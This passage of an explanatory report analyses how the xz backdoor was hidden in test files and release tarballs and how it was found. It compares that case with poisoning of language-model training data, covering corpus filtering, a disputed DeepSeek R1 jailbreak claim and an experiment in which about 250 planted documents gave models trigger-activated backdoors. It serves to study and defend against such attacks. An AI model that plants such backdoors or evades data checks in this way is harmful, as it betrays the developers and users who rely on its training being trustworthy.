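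The conditions didn't rule out every configuration in which the payload caused errors. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Red Hat's distributions began to show errors on 4 March from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory mistakes. The errors pointed to the function through which liblzma called the payload. Freund explains that the payload relied on a particular layout of the program's working memory, which some configurations didn't have.

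Jia Tan happened to have a real bug to use as cover. Users of Gentoo, another Linux distribution, had been reporting crashes since 24 February. Cox thinks a fault in the new startup feature caused them, because Gentoo did not connect its SSH server to systemd's library and so did not have the backdoor. On 5 March Jia Tan committed two real fixes for that fault. On 8 March Jia Tan made another commit and claimed that it fixed the Valgrind errors. Cox calls this last commit a misdirection, "but an effective one".

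The errors actually went away because of a commit on 9 March, in which Jia Tan replaced both test files with versions containing a corrected payload. A reviewer might well have asked why two-week-old samples needed changing, but Jia Tan gave a reason in the commit message. The originals had been "generated with random local to my machine", Jia Tan wrote, and the new ones used a constant seed so that they would be easier to reproduce in future. A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same data.

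This was a clever excuse, since careful developers do prefer test data that others can regenerate. But the message, as Cox quotes it, gives neither the seed nor the program that used it, so nobody could have reproduced the files. A reviewer could easily have checked the claim by asking for both, and Jia Tan would have struggled to provide them.

A log published by the GitHub user oogali (2024), *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests*, shows that Jia Tan also updated a sample file for RISC-V, a processor design, on 9 March, supposedly to test more of the code. Collin's review counts this update among the backdoor commits. According to the log, Jia Tan had added two RISC-V samples on 22 January and changed the first of them the next day to use a smaller dictionary, the stretch of earlier data that the compressor can refer back to. Collin recalls that he had mentioned the dictionary size himself as a reviewer,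 and that this "gave a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code".

So the preparations in the repository began about a month before 23 February, when Cox's account of the main attack starts. Other sources support Cox's dates for the main events. Lins and colleagues also say that the files were committed on 23 February and 5.6.0 was released the next day, though they wrongly call those days a Sunday and a Monday. They were a Friday and a Saturday. Debian had packaged 5.6.0 by 26 February, so any account that places the release in late March is wrong.

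Another piece of sabotage from this period was in plain text. On 28 February a commit by Jia Tan broke xz's check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. The check tries to compile a tiny program. By Collin's account, a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file made the compilation always fail, so the build treated Landlock as unavailable. The record lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the full stop. Landlock protects the xz command and not the library, so it had no part in the SSH attack, and Cox could not say exactly what Jia Tan wanted the sabotage for.

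Version 5.6.1 also hid the backdoor better. Freund noticed that the attackers had removed the names of the payload's functions, which an analyst could have searched for. They also changed how they would deliver the next update. The installer now searched the test directory for any file containing certain new markers, and if it found one, it decoded and ran the contents. Jia Tan could therefore have updated the backdoor by adding a new sample, without inventing another reason to replace old ones. Fernhout and Coldwind both searched for files with these markers and found none in either release.

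## How the backdoor was found and what could have stopped it earlier

Andres Freund, who works on the open-source database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. In March 2024 he was measuring the speed of a new feature on a machine running Debian's development version. The effect was small, so he needed the machine to be otherwise idle, but the SSH server kept using a surprising amount of processor time, as he wrote on 29 March under the name andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024). Bots that scan the internet were trying to log in with wrong user names, and the server should have used almost no processor time to reject them.

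Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records which code the processor spends its time on. Much of the time went to code inside liblzma that the profiler couldn't match to a function name, although he thought he had installed the files that supply the names. He then remembered an odd warning from the memory checker Valgrind, which had appeared in his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after he had updated some packages.

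He measured the half-second login delay only after the profiler had made him suspicious, as he explained in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). The popular version of the story wrongly has him noticing the slower logins first. According to his public warning, an attempt to log in as a nonexistent user failed after 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The client program used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both runs, so it must have spent the extra half-second waiting for the server.

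He could then use the delay to tell quickly whether the backdoor was active or had switched itself off. Even printing the server program's help text took about half a second with the backdoor active and about a hundredth of a second without it. He could therefore change one setting at a time and see the effect at once, without attaching a debugger that the payload might detect.

Rebuilding the library confused him further, because the backdoor sometimes vanished and came back on the next attempt. One cause was a bug in the altered Makefile, which could fail when the build ran too many steps at once. Then he saw the build produce the same object file more than once and replace it with a version about 50 kilobytes larger. Compilers normally give the same output for the same input, so he knew something was badly wrong. He still blamed Debian, because the code in the xz project's Git repository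 built a clean library. He changed his mind when he found that the project's own tarballs contained the part missing from the repository.

Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". His workstation had no graphical interface running, and he had switched off the feature that briefly speeds up the processor, which made the bursts of activity last longer. He thinks the bursts would have been harder to see on a modern laptop, and that an open web browser would have hidden them on most machines. LWN accepts that luck played a large part but gives some credit to free software, because it lets an outsider who notices odd behaviour trace the cause. Freund could read, rebuild and profile every program involved, whereas with a closed product he could have done little more than report that it was slow.

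### The response

Freund reported the backdoor first to Debian's security team and then to a private mailing list that Linux distributions share. He didn't tell the xz project, because one of its maintainers seemed to be involved. A distribution informed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. By the time Freund published his warning on 29 March, Florian Weimer had isolated the injected object file, and Vegard Nossum had written a script that checked whether a machine's SSH server was likely to be vulnerable.

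In *Debian Security Advisory DSA-5649-1*, issued the same day, Bonaccorso (2024) wrote that Debian knew of no affected stable release, but that compromised packages had reached its testing, unstable and experimental distributions. The advisory covered versions back to one uploaded on 1 February, three weeks before Jia Tan committed the two files that hid the backdoor, so Debian was also discarding code with no known backdoor. Debian reverted to version 5.4.5, which still dated from Jia Tan's time as a maintainer, since Jia Tan had built a release as early as 5.4.2.

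The Cloud Native Computing Foundation catalogues supply-chain attacks. Its entry on xz, *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, lists Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among the distributions that carried the compromised package, along with the package managers Homebrew and pkgsrc. They may not all have shipped a working backdoor. Arch, Homebrew and pkgsrc don't build Debian or RPM packages, so the backdoor's installer should have left their copies of the library clean. The press reported that something in the build environment had prevented the injection in Fedora 40, then still in testing, but a developer on Fedora's mailing list called this "just a confused report".

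Going back to an older version took extra work because package managers don't normally install a lower version number as an update. Some distributions therefore had to add an "epoch", a number that takes precedence over the version number.

According to a message on the Openwall list, GitHub had suspended the xz repository by 30 March. GitHub also suspended both maintainers' accounts. Collin got his account back on 2 April and the repositories reopened on 9 April, according to Tukaani. LWN complained that the suspension protected nobody and made the attack harder to analyse. Investigators could still use the copy on Collin's own server.

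Collin stopped the project's email address from forwarding to Jia Tan on 30 March. He then went through the old commits and released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May. *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* (Larabel, 2024) reports that Sam James joined Collin as a supporting maintainer. In April, Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that the attackers had used the backdoor on anyone's server.

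### Why automated checks had not caught it

One automated check, Valgrind, did report errors, both at Red Hat from 4 March and in Freund's tests. Jia Tan offered a false explanation and replaced the payload on 9 March. After the discovery, Mark W. (2024) urged readers of a Valgrind mailing list always to investigate such errors. But a maintainer of the library appeared to have already investigated these and published a fix, so other people had a good reason to stop looking.

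Fuzzing, which means testing a program with malformed input, is another automated check. Jia Tan interfered with it in July 2023 by getting OSS-Fuzz to build xz without the feature that chooses between versions of a function at startup. Lins and colleagues say this switched off checks, which helped the attackers avoid detection later. A contributor to Openwall suspects the attackers also wanted to keep the backdoor out of Google's test builds. The change ensured this, because the backdoor's installer stopped if the startup feature was off.

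This may well have been the intention, but the change probably made little difference. The installer also required a Debian or RPM package build, and a fuzzing build is neither. Even an infected library would have stayed inactive in a fuzzer, because the payload worked only inside the SSH server. The change may have helped the attackers more by preventing error reports. The startup feature did conflict with the testing tool, and a steady flow of reports might have led Collin to remove the feature, which the backdoor needed.

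Few distributions were looking for malware. Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions. Only Wolfi, a recent distribution, scanned its packages, and three of the researchers work for the company that maintains it. They also tested six open-source scanners on 1,866 projects they assumed to be harmless and on small sets of malicious ones. Most of the scanners raised many false alarms and seldom caught real malware, and those with few false alarms tended to miss too much. Much of the test malware was also simpler than the xz payload. It did things like sending a user's information to a remote server, while the xz payload made no outgoing connections and waited for a login.

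A language model might have caught the backdoor earlier. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on the compiled liblzma from versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each summarised the differences between the two libraries, then judged both sets of summaries. GPT-5 marked both sets as malicious. GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's summaries as malicious but its own as harmless.

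The test compares compiled code, so it would work no matter how well the attackers had hidden the source. But it covers only one attack, which was already famous. Both models came out more than a year after Freund's warning and may have been trained on descriptions of the backdoor. A single malicious example also can't show how often the method flags legitimate updates, which a packager would want to know.

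### Safeguards that the backdoor would have passed

The distribution maintainers whom Vu and colleagues interviewed had put most of their effort into reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so outsiders can rebuild a package to check that nobody altered it during compilation. This is a good defence against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Russian intelligence services broke into the company's build system and added malware to its updates.

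In the xz attack, the malicious code was already in the source archive, so anyone who rebuilt Debian's package from that archive under the same conditions should have got the same backdoored library. The match would have looked like proof that the package was safe. Lins and colleagues make the same point about builds that start from a compromised source archive. A bug sometimes made the backdoor vanish from Freund's rebuilds, so an outsider might have noticed a mismatch by chance, but it would have looked like an ordinary build fault.

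Others wanted distributions to generate files such as the long configure script themselves instead of trusting the copies in a tarball. Adrian Bunk (2024), in *New supply-chain security tool*, replied on 6 April that Debian had done this when it built the backdoored packages. The build still produced the backdoor because Debian generated the new script from build-to-host.m4, a template that Jia Tan had altered.

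In early April, developers at Sourceware, which hosts the GNU compiler and related tools, discussed what else might help in a thread that began with Wielaard's *Security warning about xz library compromise* (2024). Sandra Loosemore thought the bad maintainer was a much bigger problem than the build tools, and asked whether every patch should need somebody else's approval. Paul Eggert replied that approvals help catch honest mistakes but are "relatively useless" against an attack like this one, because a determined attacker could easily arrange for an accomplice to give the approval. Guinevere Larsen was less worried about the projects on the mailing list, because GDB, the GNU debugger, was already trying out a system of recorded approvals and none of the projects depended on one exhausted person. Paul Koning agreed, but feared that other small projects might also matter for security in unobvious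 ways.

The only possible second reviewer in xz was Collin, who did sometimes review changes. His audit on Tukaani records a well-meant change that waited on a branch until he gave permission to merge it, and it still introduced a fault that the developers fixed only in November 2023. He would probably have approved the two test files as well, since the project already had an explanation for unreadable samples and Jia Tan described the corrupt one accurately. Hans Jansen, who had already contributed working patches, could have served as Eggert's accomplice. If one person or group was behind both Jansen and Jia Tan, a rule requiring two approvals would only have given them a reason to promote Jansen. The rule would not have covered the tarballs anyway.

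*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a catalogue of approved software modules and claims that its rules would have countered the xz attack. The rules include review by several people, tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and transparency logs, which are public records of every signature. Nobody has tested this claim against the backdoor. The logs would have helped little, because they mainly let developers discover that someone else has signed a release in their name, and Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer who signed with the usual key. A sandbox would have helped only if it had imitated a Debian or RPM package build, because the backdoor's installer did nothing under other conditions.

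Koning also suggested building software without administrator rights. Ian Lance Taylor thought this reasonable but pointed out that it would have made no difference, because the attack did not need those rights until the finished SSH server was running. SSH servers normally run with them.

### Safeguards that would have blocked this attack

If Debian had built xz from the repository, it would have got a clean library, because the script that extracted the payload was only in the tarballs. Lins and colleagues therefore recommend that distributions take their source directly from repositories. Of the roughly 61 Debian packages they examined, all dependencies of popular internet-facing servers, only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates automatically from the tagged code. They could not establish where the code for nine others came from, and the rest used separately uploaded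 tarballs or another distribution channel. Some projects have no public repository. The maintainer of the mail server Postfix said he "would never ever want to share any of my code before it is released".

Comparing each tarball with its repository would also have exposed the extra script, but so many legitimate tarballs contain extra files that packagers would soon have learned to ignore the result. A better check is to regenerate the tarball from the repository in a known environment and compare the two. Sourceware already generates test releases automatically for some projects, including Valgrind and the GNU C library, and Mark Wielaard proposed that release managers check their tarballs against these. An xz tarball made this way would have contained the standard version of build-to-host.m4, so the comparison would have revealed Jia Tan's altered copy.

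To get past either safeguard, Jia Tan would have had to commit the altered template to Git. A developer called kpcyrd, in the same thread as Bunk, said he would consider this a win because everybody could then see the code. Bunk was sceptical. He attached the malicious template to his message and asked whether kpcyrd could find the harmful part without reading an explanation, and whether he would have found it without knowing something was there.

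Bunk was probably right that readers would have missed the template in Git. The two test files sat in the public repository for five weeks before Freund raised the alarm, and Collin missed the stray full stop that disabled Landlock in a short, readable build file. But Jia Tan went to some trouble to keep the template out of Git, which suggests that the attackers expected a public commit to be riskier. A commit would also have preserved a dated copy that anybody could compare with the original by machine. Building from the repository would have stopped this attack and made the next one riskier, though perhaps only slightly.

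*Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) starts from the way the build misused the test files. It divides a build into phases, such as configure, compile and test, and lists which files each phase may use, a rule it calls phase isolation. The backdoor broke this rule by taking its payload from the test files, which compiling a program should not involve. An LWN reader had made a similar suggestion in April 2024, that the program building the software should have no access to its test data.

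Pappas and Gazzillo's prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. A developer writes a specification that lists the command for each build phase and the files that phase must not touch. Foreman runs the phases, uses file access times to check which files each phase opened, and logs a warning if a phase opened a forbidden file. For xz, they barred the compile phase from the directory of test files. When they built the compromised version, Foreman warned that the compile phase had opened both files that hid the backdoor. The rule did not rely on any information about the backdoor, so it should also catch other attacks that compile code out of test files.

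Foreman only warns about a forbidden access and lets the build continue. Pappas and Gazzillo plan to run each phase in a sandbox that would block the access. They wrote the specification by hand after the attack, when everyone knew which directory mattered, although keeping the compiler away from test files is an obvious rule to start with. A developer who gets the specification wrong may miss an attack.

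Pappas and Gazzillo did not put the same restriction on the configure phase, which is when the backdoor first read the test files. They write that doing so would have caused dozens of false alarms, because configure does read those files. Some of these alarms may have been genuine, because the altered template made configure search the whole source tree for a marker, which opens every test file. Running Foreman on a clean release would show whether configure reads the files anyway, but they don't describe doing this.

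To get around phase isolation, an attacker would have to hide the payload in a file that the compiler is allowed to read, which would be considerably harder than moving a script into Git. The README's explanation for unreadable files covered only the test directory, so an unreadable file among the source code would have needed a new excuse. Lins and colleagues suggest committing the commands that generate a test sample and running them when the tests start, which would weaken the excuse even for test files. Jia Tan could then not have claimed that a constant seed had produced the new files without supplying the seed. However, old handmade samples would need an exemption, which an attacker could also claim.

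Other proposals would have protected the SSH server even with a backdoored liblzma on the machine. The systemd developers had already merged one on 5 March, when they stopped linking their library to liblzma. Lins and colleagues also suggest running libraries that handle untrusted data in separate processes, as Android does with the code that decodes audio and video. Code in a separate process could not have changed the SSH server's table of function addresses. But each project has to design this separation itself, and Lins and colleagues knew of no general tool for it.

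LWN expected that an attacker who found this route closed would have chosen another. Freund was a little more hopeful. He thought that a skilled person could probably insert a backdoor into some random open-source project, but that few projects would give access to as many machines as xz did. He estimated that the SSH server depends on about ten projects, and expected people to examine them much more closely from then on.

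## How much reviewers read of test files and training data

Freund expected people to examine the SSH server's dependencies more closely after the discovery. They would find another backdoor like the one in xz only if they looked inside the test files as well as the code. The comparison between xz and AI training assumes that reviewers don't look inside test files and that nobody reads training data. Researchers have counted how often reviewers comment on test code, but they know much less about how reviewers treat binary samples. Some of the best evidence about training data comes from problems that outsiders found in a corpus after developers had begun using it.

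### Test code

In code review, developers read a colleague's proposed change and comment on it. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) collected reviews from three large open-source projects, Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. They kept reviews that covered fewer than 50 files, involved at least one person besides the change's author and contained at least one comment, then counted the files that received comments. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the count on almost 69,000 pull requests from six GitHub projects, including TensorFlow and the code editor VS Code.

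| Study | What the change contained | Production files with a comment | Test-code files with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spadini and colleagues | Both kinds of file | 43% | 29% |
| Spadini and colleagues | Only one kind | 44% | 48% |
| Sun and colleagues | Both kinds of file | 36% | 27% |
| Sun and colleagues | Only one kind | 39% | 38% |

When a change contained both test files and production files, which make up the program itself, reviewers commented on 29% of the test files and 43% of the production files. Spadini and colleagues conclude that test files were almost two times less likely to be discussed, which is a little too strong. Their figure of 1.90 compares odds, meaning the number of files with a comment divided by the number without one, while the shares differ by a factor of about 1.5.

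The gap closed or reversed when a change contained only tests, so reviewers seem to neglect tests mainly when they also have production code to read. Of the ten developers who told Spadini and colleagues where they begin, seven start with the production code. They see no point in checking the tests for a change that is wrong. One of the seven would have liked to start with the tests but found them usually too poor to be useful. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of review order on GitHub, found a similar preference. Among reviews that covered both kinds of file and did not follow alphabetical order, 29% dealt with all the tests first, and most of the others began with production files.

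Reviewers have no good reason to read tests less carefully than other files. Spadini and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which files would later turn out to have bugs, and whether a file was a test was the least useful of its nine inputs.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether automation makes the neglect worse. GitHub Actions is a service that can run a project's tests on every proposed change, and a reviewer who sees that the tests have passed may not bother to read them. In two of the six projects, pandas and Spark, comments on test code dropped as soon as the project adopted the service. In three others, the typical rate of comments on test code was at or near zero both before and after. Across all six, the balance of comments between test and production code shifted by a statistically significant amount only when Sun and colleagues left out VS Code, where reviewers had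 made just 236 of 24,796 comments on test files. The differences between projects look larger and better established than any effect of automation, although Sun and colleagues describe a "sharp pivot toward production code".

Reviewers may also read a file, find nothing wrong and leave no comment, so they probably read more test code than these figures suggest. But both studies left out changes that nobody had commented on, which makes review look more thorough than it is. Reviewers were mostly looking for things other than sabotage. Spadini and colleagues sorted 600 comments on test code by hand and found that 35% suggested improvements such as clearer names, 32% were questions about what something meant, and only 9% pointed out defects.

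In large projects with many reviewers, people do read test code, and changes to test files get as much discussion as other changes. Jia Tan added the hidden payload to xz in a commit of test files, but the project had only one possible reviewer.

### Binary samples

Spadini and colleagues counted only source code, so their figures don't cover compressed samples like those in xz. A reviewer normally works from a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes, but a binary file has no readable lines. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls a thorough review of changes to such files "nearly impossible".

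Yan and colleagues also checked how many projects have binary test files. They started with 319 Debian packages that the distribution marks as high priority and could study the 66 with a valid public repository on GitHub. Their tool, which partly relies on a language model, flagged binary files among the tests of 35% of these projects and in the code of only 3%. The xz project got the highest possible score for binary test files, but this is weak evidence that the scoring works, because they designed it with the xz attack in mind. A flag means only that somebody could hide a payload in those files, as the xz attacker did.

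Maintainers sometimes knowingly accept test files that nobody has reviewed. Three days after Freund's warning, François Rigault suggested on a Fedora mailing list that this was true of the binary test files in systemd, whose library had connected xz to the SSH server. Zbyszek (2024), who works on systemd, agreed that "some of those blobs are treated as opaque". He called it a trade-off, because a damaged log file that once crashed a systemd tool is the best way to check that the bug stays fixed, and a project that refuses the file loses the test. He wrote that reviewers can fairly easily find out how the build uses a test file, and should do so. It is much harder to establish whether the file contains code that something else could extract, though he thought the risk was low. He added that nobody could review systemd's 875,000 lines of source code in a weekend either.

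Zbyszek's check is sensible, but a reviewer who applied it only to the repository would have missed the xz backdoor, because the template that decoded the samples was in the release tarballs.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since tightened its advice. In February 2025, its minimum rules for projects banned generated executables from repositories but did not cover other binaries (OpenSSF, 2025). By August 2026, OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) also banned "unreviewable binary artifacts", at the level that applies to every project, however small. The phrase leaves unclear whether a compressed test sample counts.

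Projects already make exceptions for test data in similar checks. Wuffs, a library for handling file formats safely, uses an automated tool to look for binary files in its repository. The tool's settings exclude one disk image, and a comment there identifies the file as test data and not a program to run. That is a good reason, but Jia Tan could have given the same one for the xz samples, which nobody ran as programs until a build script turned part of one into a program.

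### What happens to the text of an open corpus

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, but some research groups publish both the text and the code used to prepare it. One of the best documented datasets is FineWeb2, which a team at the AI company Hugging Face described in June 2025. It contains about 5 billion documents, or 20 terabytes of text, in more than 1,000 languages. The team took them from nearly 100 snapshots published by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web.

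Only programs process individual documents. They extract the text and remove near-duplicates, as is usual, and a classifier identifies each page's language and discards the page if its confidence is too low. Filters then remove text that looks unlike normal writing in its language, such as text that is repetitive or has too few of the language's most common words. A program also calculates the statistics used to set the cut-offs for each language.

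People design the steps. The team tried different versions on nine languages, trained small models on the results and kept the versions whose models did best on benchmarks. So the team judged the text mainly by how well a model performed after training on it. No step requires a person to approve a document before it enters the corpus.

Such a requirement would be unworkable. At one document a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would read 120,000 documents a year, so reading 5 billion would take more than 40,000 years. People can read only samples. In a related project, FineWeb-C, Hugging Face and its volunteers asked speakers of many languages to rate how educational documents from FineWeb2 were, and published the ratings for a language once it had 1,000. Volunteers could also flag documents as problematic. For a large language, though, 1,000 documents are a tiny fraction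 of the text, and whether a sample of that size would include a poisoned document depends on how many the attacker planted.

Almost nobody reads the documents, but a program processes every one of them, whereas no program examined the xz samples for hidden code. However, the filters test whether a text is in the right language and resembles ordinary writing. A fluent poisoned document would pass both tests, and its author could check this beforehand because the team has published the code.

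FineWeb2 also publishes how many near-copies of each document the program found, which may help an attacker slightly. Developers can use these counts to repeat widely copied text during training, which the team found useful when they also took quality into account. If a developer does this, planting a thousand copies of a page may affect the model more than planting one.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) are similarly pessimistic about inspection. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran to find backdoors in AI models, they consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully. The programme did not search for poisoned documents in a corpus. It concentrated on finished models, because organisations often get these from somebody else and cannot see the training data. Reese and colleagues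 therefore give good reasons to doubt that full inspection is possible, but they did not measure what a partial inspection would find.

### Problems found in public corpora after release

In March 2022 LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption, which programs had assembled from Common Crawl. Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries he suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

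LAION's own software had scored every entry for how likely its image was to be unsafe, so Thiel started with the highest-scoring entries instead of looking through billions of images. He then compared the images' fingerprints with those of known abuse images, which a program can do without anybody viewing the pictures. The scores came with the dataset, so anyone with access to the fingerprint lists could have done the same search much earlier.

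LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The clean-up depended on those lists, which cover images that investigators had already seen. Nobody has a comparable list of poisoned documents, and an attacker would normally write new documents.

Truffle Security, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reported a similar oversight in Common Crawl in February 2025. It scanned the archive for December 2024, about 2.67 billion web pages, and found 11,908 passwords and access keys that still worked. Careless web developers had left them in the code of public pages. One key appeared more than 57,000 times. A program can find credentials relatively easily because many have a standard format and the program can try each one on the service it belongs to.

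Truffle claimed in its headline that the credentials were in the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. But the archive dates from the month DeepSeek released V3, the model it used to make R1, so it is very unlikely to have been in the training data for either. Older archives probably contain similar keys. A developer may also remove credentials before training, and Common Crawl has never claimed to remove them.

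Although neither case was an attack, both show that widely used collections can contain dangerous material for a long time even when a program could identify it almost with certainty. A poisoned document is harder to identify, so developers who missed this material would presumably be no better at finding poison. The cases don't show how often a developer who deliberately looks for poison would find it. Measuring that would take a controlled experiment.

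### The claim about DeepSeek's training data

The best-known case in which someone is said to have planted text on purpose also concerns DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator's text on GitHub reached R1's training data and created a way around its guardrails. They repeat the case several times and use it as evidence that poisoning public data can give a model a backdoor.

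Banerjee and Aarne's only source for the DeepSeek attack is a post by Marco Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, one of whom claims to have carried it out. DeepSeek has not published its training data. Banerjee and Aarne date the attack to 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year. The text would have had to be online well before then, so 2025 can only be when the effect became known.

The guardrails may have failed when users gave the model the right input, but that would not prove the model had learned the text in training. Safety researchers often get past a model's guardrails with text it has never seen, and a chatbot with web search can read a page while answering. To rule out these explanations, somebody could run R1 offline, since DeepSeek has published its weights, and try the same input on a model whose training ended before the text appeared. The claim would be much stronger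 if only R1's guardrails failed, and stronger still if R1 could recite parts of the text that the user had not supplied. Banerjee and Aarne cite no test of this kind.

The claim is plausible, since developers collect public code in bulk and outsiders can publish whatever they like on GitHub. But the only evidence for it is the word of the person who made it, so the case for taking outside poisoning seriously should not depend on it.

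### What frontier laboratories disclose

The leading AI companies describe their checks on training data in a few sentences. In its May 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude 4, Anthropic names deduplication and classification among its methods of cleaning data. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes filters that reduce personal information and classifiers that help keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. Google lists deduplication and filtering for safety and quality in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic has given more detail on one check, a classifier it used in experiments to find text about weapons of mass destruction in pretraining data.

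In these passages, the companies do not say how many documents their staff read, or whether anybody searches for planted documents. They may do such searches and have good reason to keep them secret, because an attacker who knows how a search works can write text that passes it. Anthropic's researchers took part in the experiment that backdoored models with 250 documents, so that company at least has studied the problem closely.

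We can't conclude that the private checks are good, either. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text. This is a reasonable guess about how companies think, but they cite no evidence for it, and outsiders can't test it. Thiel and Truffle Security could make their findings because anyone could download LAION-5B and Common Crawl. If a private corpus contained the same material, the public would probably hear of it only from the company or an employee, so the open collections have a worse record partly because they are open.

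## The experiment that poisoned models with 250 documents

A developer searching a corpus for planted documents would want to know roughly how many an attacker needs. Until 2025, researchers mostly gave this as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data and tried four attacks. In one, the model wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The effect lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report that this attack worked even at 0.001%.

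Developers normally train larger models on more text, so if poisoning a model took a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%, an outsider would have to plant more text to poison a larger model. Zhang and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of documents mattered.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

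### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model normally got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

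Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. They judged that a rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant visibly degraded text.

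With 250 poisoned documents, the rise in perplexity was above 200 at the end of training for every size of model. The attack also worked with 500 documents but failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was about as badly affected. The models also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

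Souly and colleagues point out that a larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but also needs fewer examples to learn from. The choice of trigger probably helped the attack too. If a string hardly ever occurs in clean text, training on more clean text adds few examples of the string followed by something normal.

The experiment tested only three document counts, and the minimum needed for this behaviour is somewhere between 100 and 250. The minimum matters to a defender because a filter that removed 150 of the 250 documents at random would have left 100, which was too few in the experiment. An attacker could respond by planting 1,000, and then the filter would have to remove 900.

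### Other behaviours

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model that has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests will continue harmful text with or without a trigger, so they would have had to wait until after the later stages of training to test a backdoor that switches off refusals.

Gibberish is also a crude effect, so the researchers tried to make a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To avoid the cost of more full training runs, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poison mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had been trained on.

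In another test, Souly and colleagues started from checkpoints about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and near the end, and trained each model on batches made up entirely of poison. All three learned to switch to German after four batches, or about 4,000 passages, regardless of how much clean text they had been trained on. That is many more than 250, but German may not be harder to teach than gibberish, because the researchers also found that putting many poisoned passages in each batch makes each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate learning steps on the poison. The figure of 250 is therefore a result for one behaviour under one arrangement of the data.

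The researchers then turned to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They repeated the German experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

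The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, mattered more than dataset size. At the highest rate tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 poisoned examples were enough to push the attack's success rate past 80%. At one-sixteenth of that rate, it took 90. The fine-tuned models kept refusing harmful requests without the trigger, and the poisoned Pythia model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks, so ordinary tests would not have exposed either attack.

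### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison. They had only three cases to compare and did not try to draw a general rule.

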